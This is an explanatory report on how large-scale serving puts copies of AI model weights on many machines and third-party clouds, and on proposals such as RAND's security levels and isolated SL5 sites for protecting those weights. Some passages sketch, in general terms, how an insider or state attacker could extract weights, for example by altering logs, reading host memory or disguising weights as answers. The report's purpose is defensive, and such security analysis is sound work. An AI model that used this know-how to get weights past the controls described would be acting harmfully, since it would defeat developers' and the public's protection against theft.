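# Serving Costs and the Confidentiality of AI Model Weights

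## How a deployed model's weights come to sit on thousands of machines

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model answers a question by running the text through a long series of multiplications and additions that use those numbers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the largest models have between several hundred billion and a few trillion weights. A company that sells access to such a model must load the weights onto every group of machines that answers requests. To keep prices low and answers quick, it needs many machines in many places, some of them in buildings run by other companies, but the weights are easier to keep secret when fewer machines hold them.

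Secrecy matters because a stolen copy is a working model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its study of how to secure weights, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both among the most capable models at the time. A thief pays none of that, but needs chips to run the model on and the model's architecture, meaning the order and layout of its calculations. An expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word-pieces that language models read and write (about four tokens to every three English words).

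A developer cannot revoke leaked weights the way it can change a leaked password. It can train a new model, but the old file still works for whoever holds it, without the developer's filters or monitoring, and is as easy to copy as any other file. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, by 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

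### From a question to an answer

A user's request first reaches an API server, an ordinary computer that receives text from outside and sends answers back. Programs called load balancers then pick a group of machines with spare capacity. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) describes this layout for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose system took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion in one day.

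The machines then do two jobs, which DeepSeek runs as separate services. In prefill, they run all of the user's text through the model and store the intermediate results in the KV cache. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, reading the weights again for each token. Both jobs run on accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Because the weights are reread constantly, they have to sit in the accelerators' own fast memory. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token (DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion), but the next token may need a different fraction, so all the weights stay loaded.

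A replica is a group of accelerators that together hold one full copy of the weights and can answer requests. A model's serving fleet is all of its replicas, in every location.

### From central storage to the chip

When training ends, the developer stores the finished file centrally, usually in a data centre and usually encrypted, with the key in a separate key management service. A developer that serves customers on several continents normally keeps further copies in regional storage, close to the servers. This avoids sending the file across an ocean each time a server starts, since a link of 10 gigabits a second needs more than 13 minutes to carry one terabyte (TB).

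The file then goes from regional storage to the server, and the loading time depends heavily on the speed of the storage. In tests on a small model of about 16 gigabytes (GB), *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports first reads of 34.7 megabytes a second from a shared network drive and 130 from storage attached to the server. At those speeds, a 1 TB model would take about eight hours to load from the network drive and two from the attached storage. The four fast solid-state disks in *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of start-up times, could deliver 25 GB a second, enough to load the same model in about 40 seconds. An operator who wants servers to start quickly therefore has a strong reason to keep a copy of the weights on each server's own disk.

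The server next reads the file into its main memory and passes it from there to the accelerators. The copy in main memory tends to stay. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that the operating system kept the small model's weights there after the first load, so later restarts took about 11 seconds regardless of the kind of storage the file had come from. Some serving systems also load weights before anyone has requested the model. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes two of them. DeepServe loads the models it predicts will be needed into main memory, and WarmServe loads them onto idle GPUs. A machine can therefore hold a full copy of a model for hours without answering a request. *InstantInfer* (2026) points out that loading models early has limits, because a server may not have the main memory to spare and the forecast of which models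 will be needed may be wrong.

Operators also have to load the weights more than once. *InstantInfer* says they are loaded again when an operator swaps models in and out on demand, when a burst of requests requires more replicas, when the developer updates the weights or changes how they are split across chips, and when a machine crashes.

Model weights are encrypted in transit and in storage, and may also be encrypted on the server's disk, but the server normally decrypts them as it loads them into main memory. After that, they are in plain form both in memory and on the links between chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list who can then read them, given enough privilege: the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers), another customer on the same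 machine, or a person standing next to it. The server decrypts the weights because chips need their actual values to do ordinary arithmetic with them. Homomorphic encryption methods allow calculation on data while it stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that they are not yet usable at the scale and speed that serving requires.

Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent a machine's operator from reading data and weights while they are in use, and it changes where the weights are decrypted. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the weights reach the server still encrypted. The server must produce an attestation, a signed hardware report of what software it is running, before a key service releases the key into a protected virtual machine. The weights are then decrypted inside that virtual machine, where the operator cannot read them.

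### Counting the copies

Take a model of one trillion parameters (another word for the individual weights) at one byte each. The file is 1 TB, or 1,000 GB. Nvidia's B200 accelerator has 183 GB of usable memory, by Asad and Grunseid's figure, and their test server held eight of them. Eight chips give

8 × 183 GB = 1,464 GB,

so one server can hold the whole model, with 464 GB left over for the KV cache and other working data. A fleet of 100,000 such chips fills 12,500 servers and holds up to 12,500 copies in accelerator memory. If each server also keeps the file on its disk, there are 12,500 more, and if the file lingers in main memory as well, the total comes to 37,500. These are ceilings. A real fleet usually serves several models at once, and some of its machines are always idle or broken.

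The example is realistic. The standard recipe in *DeepSeek V3*, from the makers of the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, puts one copy of that 671-billion-parameter model on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Newer models are larger, though developers often store them more compactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that stores its expert layers, the bulk of the model, at four bits (half a byte) per parameter. The model takes up somewhat more than 0.8 TB, which fits on the B200 server above. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It would need two such servers at one byte per parameter, but at four bits it would fit on one, with only 64 GB to spare. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, so neither model's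 weights are secret, but they give an idea of the sizes involved.

Engineers can also spread one copy over several servers. They do so when a model is too big for one server, and often even when it would fit, because each chip then stores less of the model and has more room for the KV cache. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a DeepSeek deployment on 12 servers with 96 Nvidia H100 chips. Each server's eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, too little for the 671 GB model, so a copy needs at least two servers, and the 12 servers could have held six copies. The engineers spread the model more widely than that, with separate groups of machines for prefill and decode. Each group needs a complete set of weights, so the 96 chips may hold as few as two copies. For the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving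 DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports both a single-server set-up, tuned for quick answers to one user, and one that spreads the experts over 16 chips, tuned for total output.

Applied to the trillion-parameter model and the fleet of 100,000 chips, these choices change the count of copies by a factor of twelve:

| How the chips hold the model | Chips per copy | Copies in accelerator memory | Servers holding some of the weights |
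|---|---|---|---|
| Four bits per parameter, two copies to a server | 4 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| One byte per parameter, one copy to a server | 8 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| One copy over two servers | 16 | 6,250 | 12,500 |
| One copy over six servers | 48 | about 2,080 | 12,500 |

Splitting a model across servers cuts the number of full copies in accelerator memory, but every server still holds a piece, and its disk may well hold the whole file. RAND warns that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model's weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, and that a thief can reduce each weight to four bits and still have a model that performs decently. Faster software does reduce the number of servers, because higher output per chip lets an operator handle the same load with fewer replicas, according to vLLM.

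### Copies, machines, sites and operators

The "spread" of a model's weights can refer to several quantities, including the number of copies and the number of machines that hold them. An operator that switches to four-bit weights may fit two copies on hardware that previously held one, which adds copies without adding machines. The number of machines can also grow while the number of copies stays the same, if engineers split each copy across more machines as the fleet expands.

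A single company can run the same model at many sites. Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out models from many developers, has an option that sends a customer's request to any supported commercial region in the world, as HKU SPACE's *Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference* describes. A model on that option has to be ready in all of those regions.

That company is the operator, the organisation that runs the machines or the building in which the weights sit. A developer that sells its model through Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure has three operators besides itself. Each has its own staff, administrative tools and habits, which the developer may not be able to see clearly. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Amazon keeps each developer's models in a separate deployment account that the developer cannot enter.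 This protects customers' data from the developer, but it also prevents the developer's security team from checking on the weights there. Poolside, one of the developers on Bedrock, tells its customers that its models are encrypted at rest in that account. This guards against a stolen disk but does little against an operator that also controls the running machine. Cohere's *Security Model* states that, without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". How much any of the four operators adds to the odds of theft is disputed.

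### RAND's five Security Levels

Most discussion of how well a company protects its weights uses a scale from the same 2024 RAND study. Each Security Level, from SL1 to SL5, is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and RAND listed the measures it considered the minimum for each. The levels are cumulative. The table gives the measures most relevant to machines that hold weights.

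| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND asks of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted storage; an ordinary cloud data centre will do |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Weights on servers only, never laptops; keys in a key management system; a watch on every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, the company's own staff | A small number of centrally managed storage locations; no machine shared with another organisation; several people must approve each new full copy |
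| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate set-ups, at least a room of their own; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing where available |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that run the model and cannot output its weights |

Security requirements begin to constrain large-scale serving at SL3. RAND lets a developer approve a fixed number of copies in advance, so software can add replicas as demand rises, but only up to that number. SL3 also bans sharing machines, which rules out the cheapest kind of cloud rental. RAND doubted that a cloud company's standard service could meet SL4.

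The SL4 limit on outgoing data is even harder to reconcile with a busy service. RAND suggests, as an example, that the data leaving a protected set-up in a year should total no more than 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes (some 400 tokens of text) a second. LMSYS measured 4,670 output tokens a second from each server running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At that rate, a single server would send out more than ten times the limit, even if it counted as its own set-up. RAND said that the threshold needed more research, and its experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and what they cost.

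They broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop anyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND itself wrote in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5. It expected production use at that level to need many copies of the sealed devices, and knew of no such devices in existence. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level.

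Developers and security researchers have proposed four ways to handle the conflict between serving a model widely and keeping its weights secret. A developer can run the model wherever it finds capacity and rely on sound conventional security at each site. It can serve the model from a few dedicated, isolated sites, such as the purpose-built SL5 facilities that RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes. It can use other companies' machines but release the key to the weights only to hardware that has passed attestation. Or it can sell access to smaller models, often trained on the outputs of the largest, and keep the largest inside the company.

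## The case for running a model wherever capacity can be found

Accelerators are scarce, and an AI developer that cannot get enough of them has to ration its models. Anthropic did so in early 2026. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company was struggling to serve the software developers who use Claude, and had responded with tight usage caps and a shift towards usage-based pricing. A customer who hits a cap may go to a competitor. AI developers that run their models wherever they find capacity accept extra copies of the weights to stay in business.

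Anthropic wants to list its shares, so it has had to publish a prospectus explaining its position in unusual detail. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on 26 October. As Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), the company describes the market for compute (computing capacity) as "intensely competitive". Its three main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic warns investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs".

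A developer with only one such supplier would depend on a competitor to stay in business. With several, it can move work when one runs short and negotiate better terms because it is able to leave. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* lists resilience, flexibility and competitive leverage as benefits to the company of using both Amazon's and Google's chips. The threat to leave is only credible if the model already runs well on another supplier's machines. Anthropic spent years building software that decides which jobs to run on which chips in which cloud, and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, quotes its description of the result as "a single, fungible pool". This matters for security because capacity is only interchangeable if the weights are ready wherever the software might send a request, which puts copies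 of Claude in all of the suppliers' buildings.

Suppliers may also fail to deliver. By early November Anthropic had made about $895 billion of future commitments of all kinds, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). About $214 billion of that is for arrangements that one side may still cancel, or that depend on the supplier first finding money, a building or a permit. A $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its best efforts to raise the financing. A buyer who expects some suppliers to fail to deliver has good reason to sign with more of them than it needs.

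Customers are another reason to run a model in many places. More than 100,000 of them use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to an Anthropic count reported in Wccftech's *Amazon Doubles Down On Anthropic With $5 Billion Fresh Injection*, and Rijo notes that Anthropic pays fees to cloud companies on nearly half of its sales. Banks, hospitals and governments often need a model to run in their own region to comply with rules on where data may go. Anthropic is adding capacity in Asia and Europe for them, and says that it chooses democratic countries with secure supply chains. On Bedrock, a request that must stay in one region costs 10 percent more than one that Amazon may send anywhere.

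Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. That the company paid the higher price suggests that the shortage is real and that it thought rationing would cost it more.

### Who runs the machines

Anthropic's four largest hosts all build AI models that compete with Claude. The table combines Rijo's account of the first prospectus with the revised minimums from the amended version a week later, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

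| Operator | What it supplies | Anthropic's commitment | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs and cloud capacity | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Investor; sells Claude on Vertex AI; develops Gemini |
| Amazon | Trainium chips and cloud capacity | At least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | Investor; sells Claude on Bedrock; develops its own models |
| Microsoft | Azure cloud capacity | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | Investor; sells Claude on Azure; develops its own models |
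| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs at its Colossus sites | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Develops Grok |

Anthropic owes the three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, although, as Sean points out, it pays only as the cloud companies deliver that capacity. If Anthropic came to distrust one company's security, it could remove its weights but would still have to pay.

Anthropic also draws on a longer list of smaller operators beyond the big four. It has announced a $50 billion programme of American data centres with Fluidstack. Forkast reports a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra for 133 megawatts of hydro-powered capacity in Norway, and preliminary talks with Meta, which would add another competitor to Anthropic's suppliers. Converge Digest describes these arrangements together as a deliberate policy of not depending on any single cloud company, chip vendor or data centre operator.

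Nobody outside the company can be sure that the list is complete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. The prospectus never mentions Akamai, although Akamai's filings disclose a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion. A contract does not prove that a site holds Claude's weights today, because much of the capacity does not exist yet and Anthropic will use some of it for training. Amazon's chips certainly do hold them, since Anthropic says that it trains and serves Claude on over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

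OpenAI has moved the same way. It built its business on Microsoft's Azure cloud, then signed further agreements with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon during 2025. Amazon now also resells OpenAI's models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets rules for storing traffic to "all OpenAI models other than" four whose weights anyone can download, so the service must include models whose weights OpenAI keeps secret. Amazon holds the models on Bedrock in its own accounts, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, has left weights with a company that builds competing models.

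Google, by contrast, designs its own accelerators, runs its own data centres and owns the cloud through which it sells Gemini, so it can serve its models worldwide without giving the weights to another company. Its own staff could still steal the weights, and it has as many machines to protect as anyone else, but it does not have to worry about what a host's executives might do. Few developers could copy this arrangement, and none could do so quickly.

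### The SpaceX agreement

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. SpaceX is a competing AI developer and was then training its Grok 5 model at a second site, Colossus II. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available within the month. At eight GPUs to a server, that is over 27,500 servers, more than twice the fleet in the worked example above.

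On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the amount that most paying subscribers could use Claude Code, its programming tool, in any five-hour period. It also stopped lowering the limit at busy times for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised the limits for businesses that send requests directly to its Opus models. This is the best evidence available for the view that developers should take capacity where they find it. A shortage that had led the company to ration use eased because it was willing to use a competitor's building.

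The price came out two weeks later, when SpaceX published its own prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (as quoted in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses both companies' filings to trace how the deal then grew. By June it covered about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites, and neither side could give notice in the first three months. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion in total, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which it expects to do in December. Neither side can now use the 90-day clause before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

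Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that SpaceX had requested the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, it could easily pass the capacity to other customers. If they ended, Anthropic would have about three months to move the traffic elsewhere and erase every copy of its weights from the disks and memory of tens of thousands of machines it does not own. Anthropic also had only weeks to check the building, the staff and the network, because it was taking over 220,000 GPUs within a month. Its announcement does not describe how it protects the weights there.

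SpaceX has a strong commercial reason not to steal the model weights. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. SpaceX would risk losing that income if a theft were discovered. This deterrent weakens once either side has given notice, because SpaceX then has less income left to lose.

### Anthropic Direct

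Anthropic plans to rely less on its competitors' data centres over time. Under a programme its prospectus calls Anthropic Direct, the company will lease chips in data centres set aside for its own use. It began signing the leases and purchase commitments around the end of September 2026, and Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic secures the data centre space early but waits to commit to particular chips until it knows better what it needs. It intends to replace the expensive short-term capacity with these sites as they open, and expects them to make up a growing share of its compute.

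Outside partners will find the land and power for Anthropic's new sites and will manage the data centres after they open. A site with a single tenant satisfies RAND's SL3 ban on shared machines, but the staff who walk the aisles and replace broken parts will still work for other companies. The total number of operators will also be higher for some years, because the new sites will open while Anthropic still has commitments to Amazon and Google, which run to 2033 and beyond. Anthropic's stated reasons for the programme are long-term economic advantage and less dependence on competitors, so any gain in security is a by-product.

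### Who can reach the weights when a cloud company resells a model

A cloud company can resell a model in two ways, and Amazon does both with Claude. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the machines and the serving software and keeps Anthropic's staff out, as Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the models and Amazon handles only sign-in, permissions and billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. AWS tells customers that this second service falls outside its security certifications and audits. Customers may see little difference between the two, but different people are in charge of the weights. Even on the second service, the developer may be renting its machines from a cloud company, and that company's staff would still look after the building.

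A listing on Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Foundry likewise shows that a customer can buy Claude through a Google or Microsoft account, but not who runs the machines.

Where the cloud company does run them, the developer relies on both contracts and engineering. Amazon's engineering is the better documented. Its servers use a design called Nitro, which puts the controls of the physical machine on cards separate from the customer's work. According to conference slides by AWS (2026), no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a virtual machine running on it, and Amazon has written this restriction into its service terms. The hypervisor has no command line, and a security chip guards against unauthorised changes to the machine's basic software.

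Amazon has built a newer serving system, Mantle, on the same principle. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that AWS operators have no technical way to access customers' data. AWS adds that the parts of Mantle that handle model weights also produce attestations.

Amazon made these promises to customers who worry about their prompts, but they also help the developer. The weights and the prompts are in the same machine's memory while the model runs, so an engineer who cannot read one should not be able to read the other. This is real protection against a dishonest or bribed employee acting alone, and better than many developers could build for themselves. It is much weaker against Amazon as a company, because Amazon designs the cards and the security chip, writes the hypervisor and decides which software counts as genuine. People with enough authority over all of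 those could in principle read the weights. Mantle also may not cover the most valuable weights, because Amazon serves Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, only through a different endpoint.

### The dispute over cloud hosts and Anthropic's promises

The main objection to using many hosts is that each host's staff and executives could steal the weights. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this a specific charge in November 2025 in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He starts from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published rules for handling dangerous models. For models that needed its ASL-3 level of security, Anthropic had committed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its list of those attackers included corporate espionage teams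 but excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

Habryka then argues that Anthropic could not stop an espionage team that worked for one of its hosts. Customers can use Claude in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft regions, so the weights are presumably in many of those companies' ordinary data centres. Anthropic is unlikely to have cameras there, or access logs that the host could not alter. An executive who wanted the weights could have staff change a log, or put a new Claude server on a machine of their choice, and then work on it undisturbed. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights, because data centres do not yet routinely use most of the protections that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend. Habryka thought it about 50 percent likely that at least one of the three companies had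 a team able to do this, and about 6 percent likely that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic had made a promise incompatible with this hosting, though he did not consider the hosting itself especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud it uses, without exception, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Clinton and Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, then pointed to an amendment from May of that year that had removed "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the promise covered. The policy defined these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

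Much of the discussion that followed was about whether a host's employees count as insiders. Habryka said that everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own people, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom have this kind of access, while the wider reading would exempt two or three thousand people. Karnofsky thought it natural to include partners' staff, and cited the US cybersecurity agency's definition. He later explained that he meant only people with authorised access to the weights, very few of whom work for hosts. Habryka pointed out that this narrower reading no longer exempts a technician who can walk up to the machine but has no authority to touch the weights, and that Anthropic has promised to stop such a person. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic has strong protection against such people, though he said he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners.

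The argument therefore depended on whether someone with physical access at a host could get the weights out. Habryka was reasoning from general industry practice. Anthropic knew its own arrangements and would not publish them, which is a normal precaution but leaves outsiders with only the company's word. Amazon's account of Nitro and Mantle supports Anthropic if the thief is a lone technician, but it does little to rebut the case that most concerned Habryka, in which a senior executive orders the theft.

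Habryka's evidence on location is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic lists 27 Amazon regions in which customers can call Claude, from Cape Town to Stockholm. Only seven of them let a customer keep a request within that one region, which requires a working copy of the model there. In the other 20, Amazon may send the request to another region, so not all of them need a copy loaded at any given moment. Habryka also suspected that the new partnership with Microsoft had exposed Claude to even less capable attackers, but he based this on Microsoft's reputation for poorer data centre security and said he was not confident of it. Seven regions on one cloud are still enough for his argument, which requires only one data centre where the host controls physical access and the logs.

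Karnofsky also questioned whether the scenario matters, and this may be the best defence of using many hosts. He doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to rob their partners, or that executives would approve of it. He wanted ASL-3 to address the danger from individual terrorists and small groups, and a cloud company that stole Claude would add little to that danger. The hosts' financial interests support his view. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic, earn fees on its sales and hold $276 billion of its minimum commitments, all of which they would endanger by stealing from it. Habryka answered that large companies do sometimes take such risks, and compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

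Karnofsky's defence is weaker now than when he made it. He made an exception for AI far more capable than that of late 2025. Anthropic has since released the Mythos models, which it offers only to customers who pass a check, presumably because the models could be dangerous if misused. As models become more useful for building their successors or breaking into computers, a competitor or a government has more to gain from a copy, while the commercial penalty for being caught stays roughly the same.

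Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe version 3.0 as the policy's most significant update yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

Under the old version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It now argues that some of those commitments make sense only under certain conditions. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Habryka, who agreed that the old policy had been "obviously unworkable" and said that Anthropic should never have published it.

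According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company now divides its promises between two documents. The RSP remains a voluntary statement of what Anthropic believes best practice should be. A separate compliance framework covers how Anthropic protects model weights, and the company uses it to meet its obligations under SB 53, California's law on frontier model developers.

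## The case for a few dedicated, isolated serving sites

Financial ties discourage Amazon, Google and Microsoft from stealing Claude's weights, but they do not restrain a foreign intelligence service, which may also be willing to spend far more on the theft. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 standard to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with skills years ahead of published research, a budget of up to $1 billion, and state infrastructure and access built up over decades.

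Such an attacker needs only one copy of the weights and can pick the least protected site that holds one. Defences that might stop the attacker include shielded buildings, closely vetted staff and specially designed chips, but no company could put all of these into every data centre where it rents machines. People who worry most about theft by states therefore want developers to keep their most valuable weights at a few purpose-built sites. RAND and the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the standard, have each published a design. RAND's facility would answer requests from approved outside users, while the Task Force's network would serve only the developer's own staff.

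### RAND's secure inference data centre

On 4 August 2026, RAND published its design for a secure data centre for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A facility that only does inference is easier to isolate than one that also trains models, because training needs huge amounts of incoming data and researchers who keep changing the code. RAND wants to protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data from tampering as well as theft. An attacker who secretly altered a model that an emergency service relies on could do as much harm as one who copied it.

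The design divides the facility's systems into partitions, each of which has a narrow job and can reach the others only through a defined channel. In an ordinary data centre, a hacker who takes over the server that receives requests can often move on to more important machines. With strict partitions, the hacker would control a machine that can do little besides pass text along.

Data diodes control the traffic between the inside and the outside. A data diode is a link that physically carries data in only one direction, typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end, a sensor at the other and no return path, so software cannot reverse it. Ordinary internet connections depend on the receiver confirming what has arrived. A diode blocks those confirmations, so the sender has to include extra data that lets the receiver repair any losses. A diode on the incoming line prevents the weights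 from leaving by the route that requests use. Answers still have to get out, and a diode on the outgoing line would carry weights as easily as text, so the facility also has to check what it releases.

The partitions exchange messages under formally verified protocols. Formal verification proves mathematically that software or hardware meets its written specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Engineers could prove, for example, that the outgoing partition releases only text of limited length, and only in reply to a request it has on record. The proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, so a thief might still signal through the timing of the answers if nobody thought to rule that out. Proofs also become much harder as programs grow, which is one reason RAND gives each component as few features as possible. RAND calls its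 method "concept-to-circuit", meaning that the security engineering runs from the overall plan down to the chips.

The software in the facility stays fixed, and few people are allowed inside. Fixing the software prevents malicious updates, which are one of the easiest ways into a secure system, and keeps the proofs valid. But the operator cannot quickly adopt faster serving software or repair a newly discovered flaw. Because so few people can enter, a broken accelerator may also have to wait for a planned visit.

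### One request, from question to answer

This example route uses components that RAND describes, though a real facility might arrange them differently. Suppose an officer at an emergency agency asks the model which hospitals a chemical spill is likely to affect first. An intake server outside the protected area checks the officer's identity, puts the question into a fixed format and numbers it. A diode then carries the question into the protected area, to a receiving partition that holds no weights. This partition discards anything in the wrong format and passes the rest over a verified protocol to the partition with the accelerators.

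The accelerators run prefill and decode as they would in any other data centre. The answer goes to an outgoing partition, which checks its format and length and releases it through a second diode. The agency's server then uses the number to match the answer to the question.

A hacker who had taken over the intake server could send hostile text into the facility but would get back only answers in the permitted format. To steal the weights, a hacker who controlled a machine with access to them would have to disguise them as answers and send them out no faster than the outgoing partition allowed.

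Many commercial customers would find such a service frustrating. A programming tool like Claude Code runs a command on the customer's computer, reads the result and runs another, sometimes for hours. Each exchange would have to pass through both diodes and all the checks. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for many uses, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

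RAND also concludes that operators could build such a facility today with proven technologies, although its 2024 study had found that nobody could yet reach SL5. The two findings are compatible because engineers have used data diodes and formal proofs for many years but have not necessarily combined them in a data centre for frontier models. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. A prototype would show how many requests such a site can handle and whether skilled attackers can get the weights out.

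### The SL5 Task Force's standard

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. About 100 people contribute to its technical work, including security engineers from leading AI developers, government specialists and staff of data centre companies. The task force's first draft, from March 2026, supplements the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

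Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer whose models can almost do AI research without human help. They expect its best models to be worth more to the developer for doing research than as products, so they give the public no access to any part of their design. A developer that used this design for its best model would have to serve customers with a different model.

The outer layer of the design, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It contains one or more Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected weights and every system that works on them directly.

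| | Weight Enclave | Rest of the SL5 Network |
|---|---|---|
| Work done there | Training, fine-tuning and running the protected model; studying its internal workings | Experiments that the model designs; researchers' daily work; less dangerous models |
| Software | Only programs that the developer has tested and signed | Untested programs too, on confined machines with few privileges |
| Location | A single building | Several sites, which may include a city office |
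| Links to other sites | No direct network link to another enclave | Encrypted links |

Dividing the network this way lets research continue at a reasonable speed. An AI system can write and run an untested experiment in the outer layer because the protected weights are not there to steal. Programmers have to finish, test and sign each program before they bring it into an enclave, where they cannot write and try out code on a live machine.

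Both layers occupy what the standard calls Red Zones, which follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Two people with the highest of five vetting grades must be present at all times, and someone with that grade must escort everyone else, including a technician from the chip supplier. Equipment that processes the weights also needs shielding that cuts its radio emissions to one ten-billionth of their power, because a capable attacker can recover information from stray signals.

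### Limiting what can leave an enclave

Guards and shielding can fail, so Thiergart and colleagues also require hardware that caps the speed of the outgoing line. Even an undetected intruder would then need a long time to send out a file as large as the weights. Under the standard, each developer would set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

For a model of 1 TB, a developer might want the copying to take at least a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the line could carry

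1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,500,000 seconds ≈ 32,000 bytes a second,

or about 8,000 tokens of text. That is 20 times what RAND's example for SL4 would allow, but two servers running DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the speed LMSYS measured would still more than fill the line. A site with 1,000 of them that sent out everything it generated would need a cap nearly 600 times higher, and a thief who used the whole line could then copy the weights in about 15 hours.

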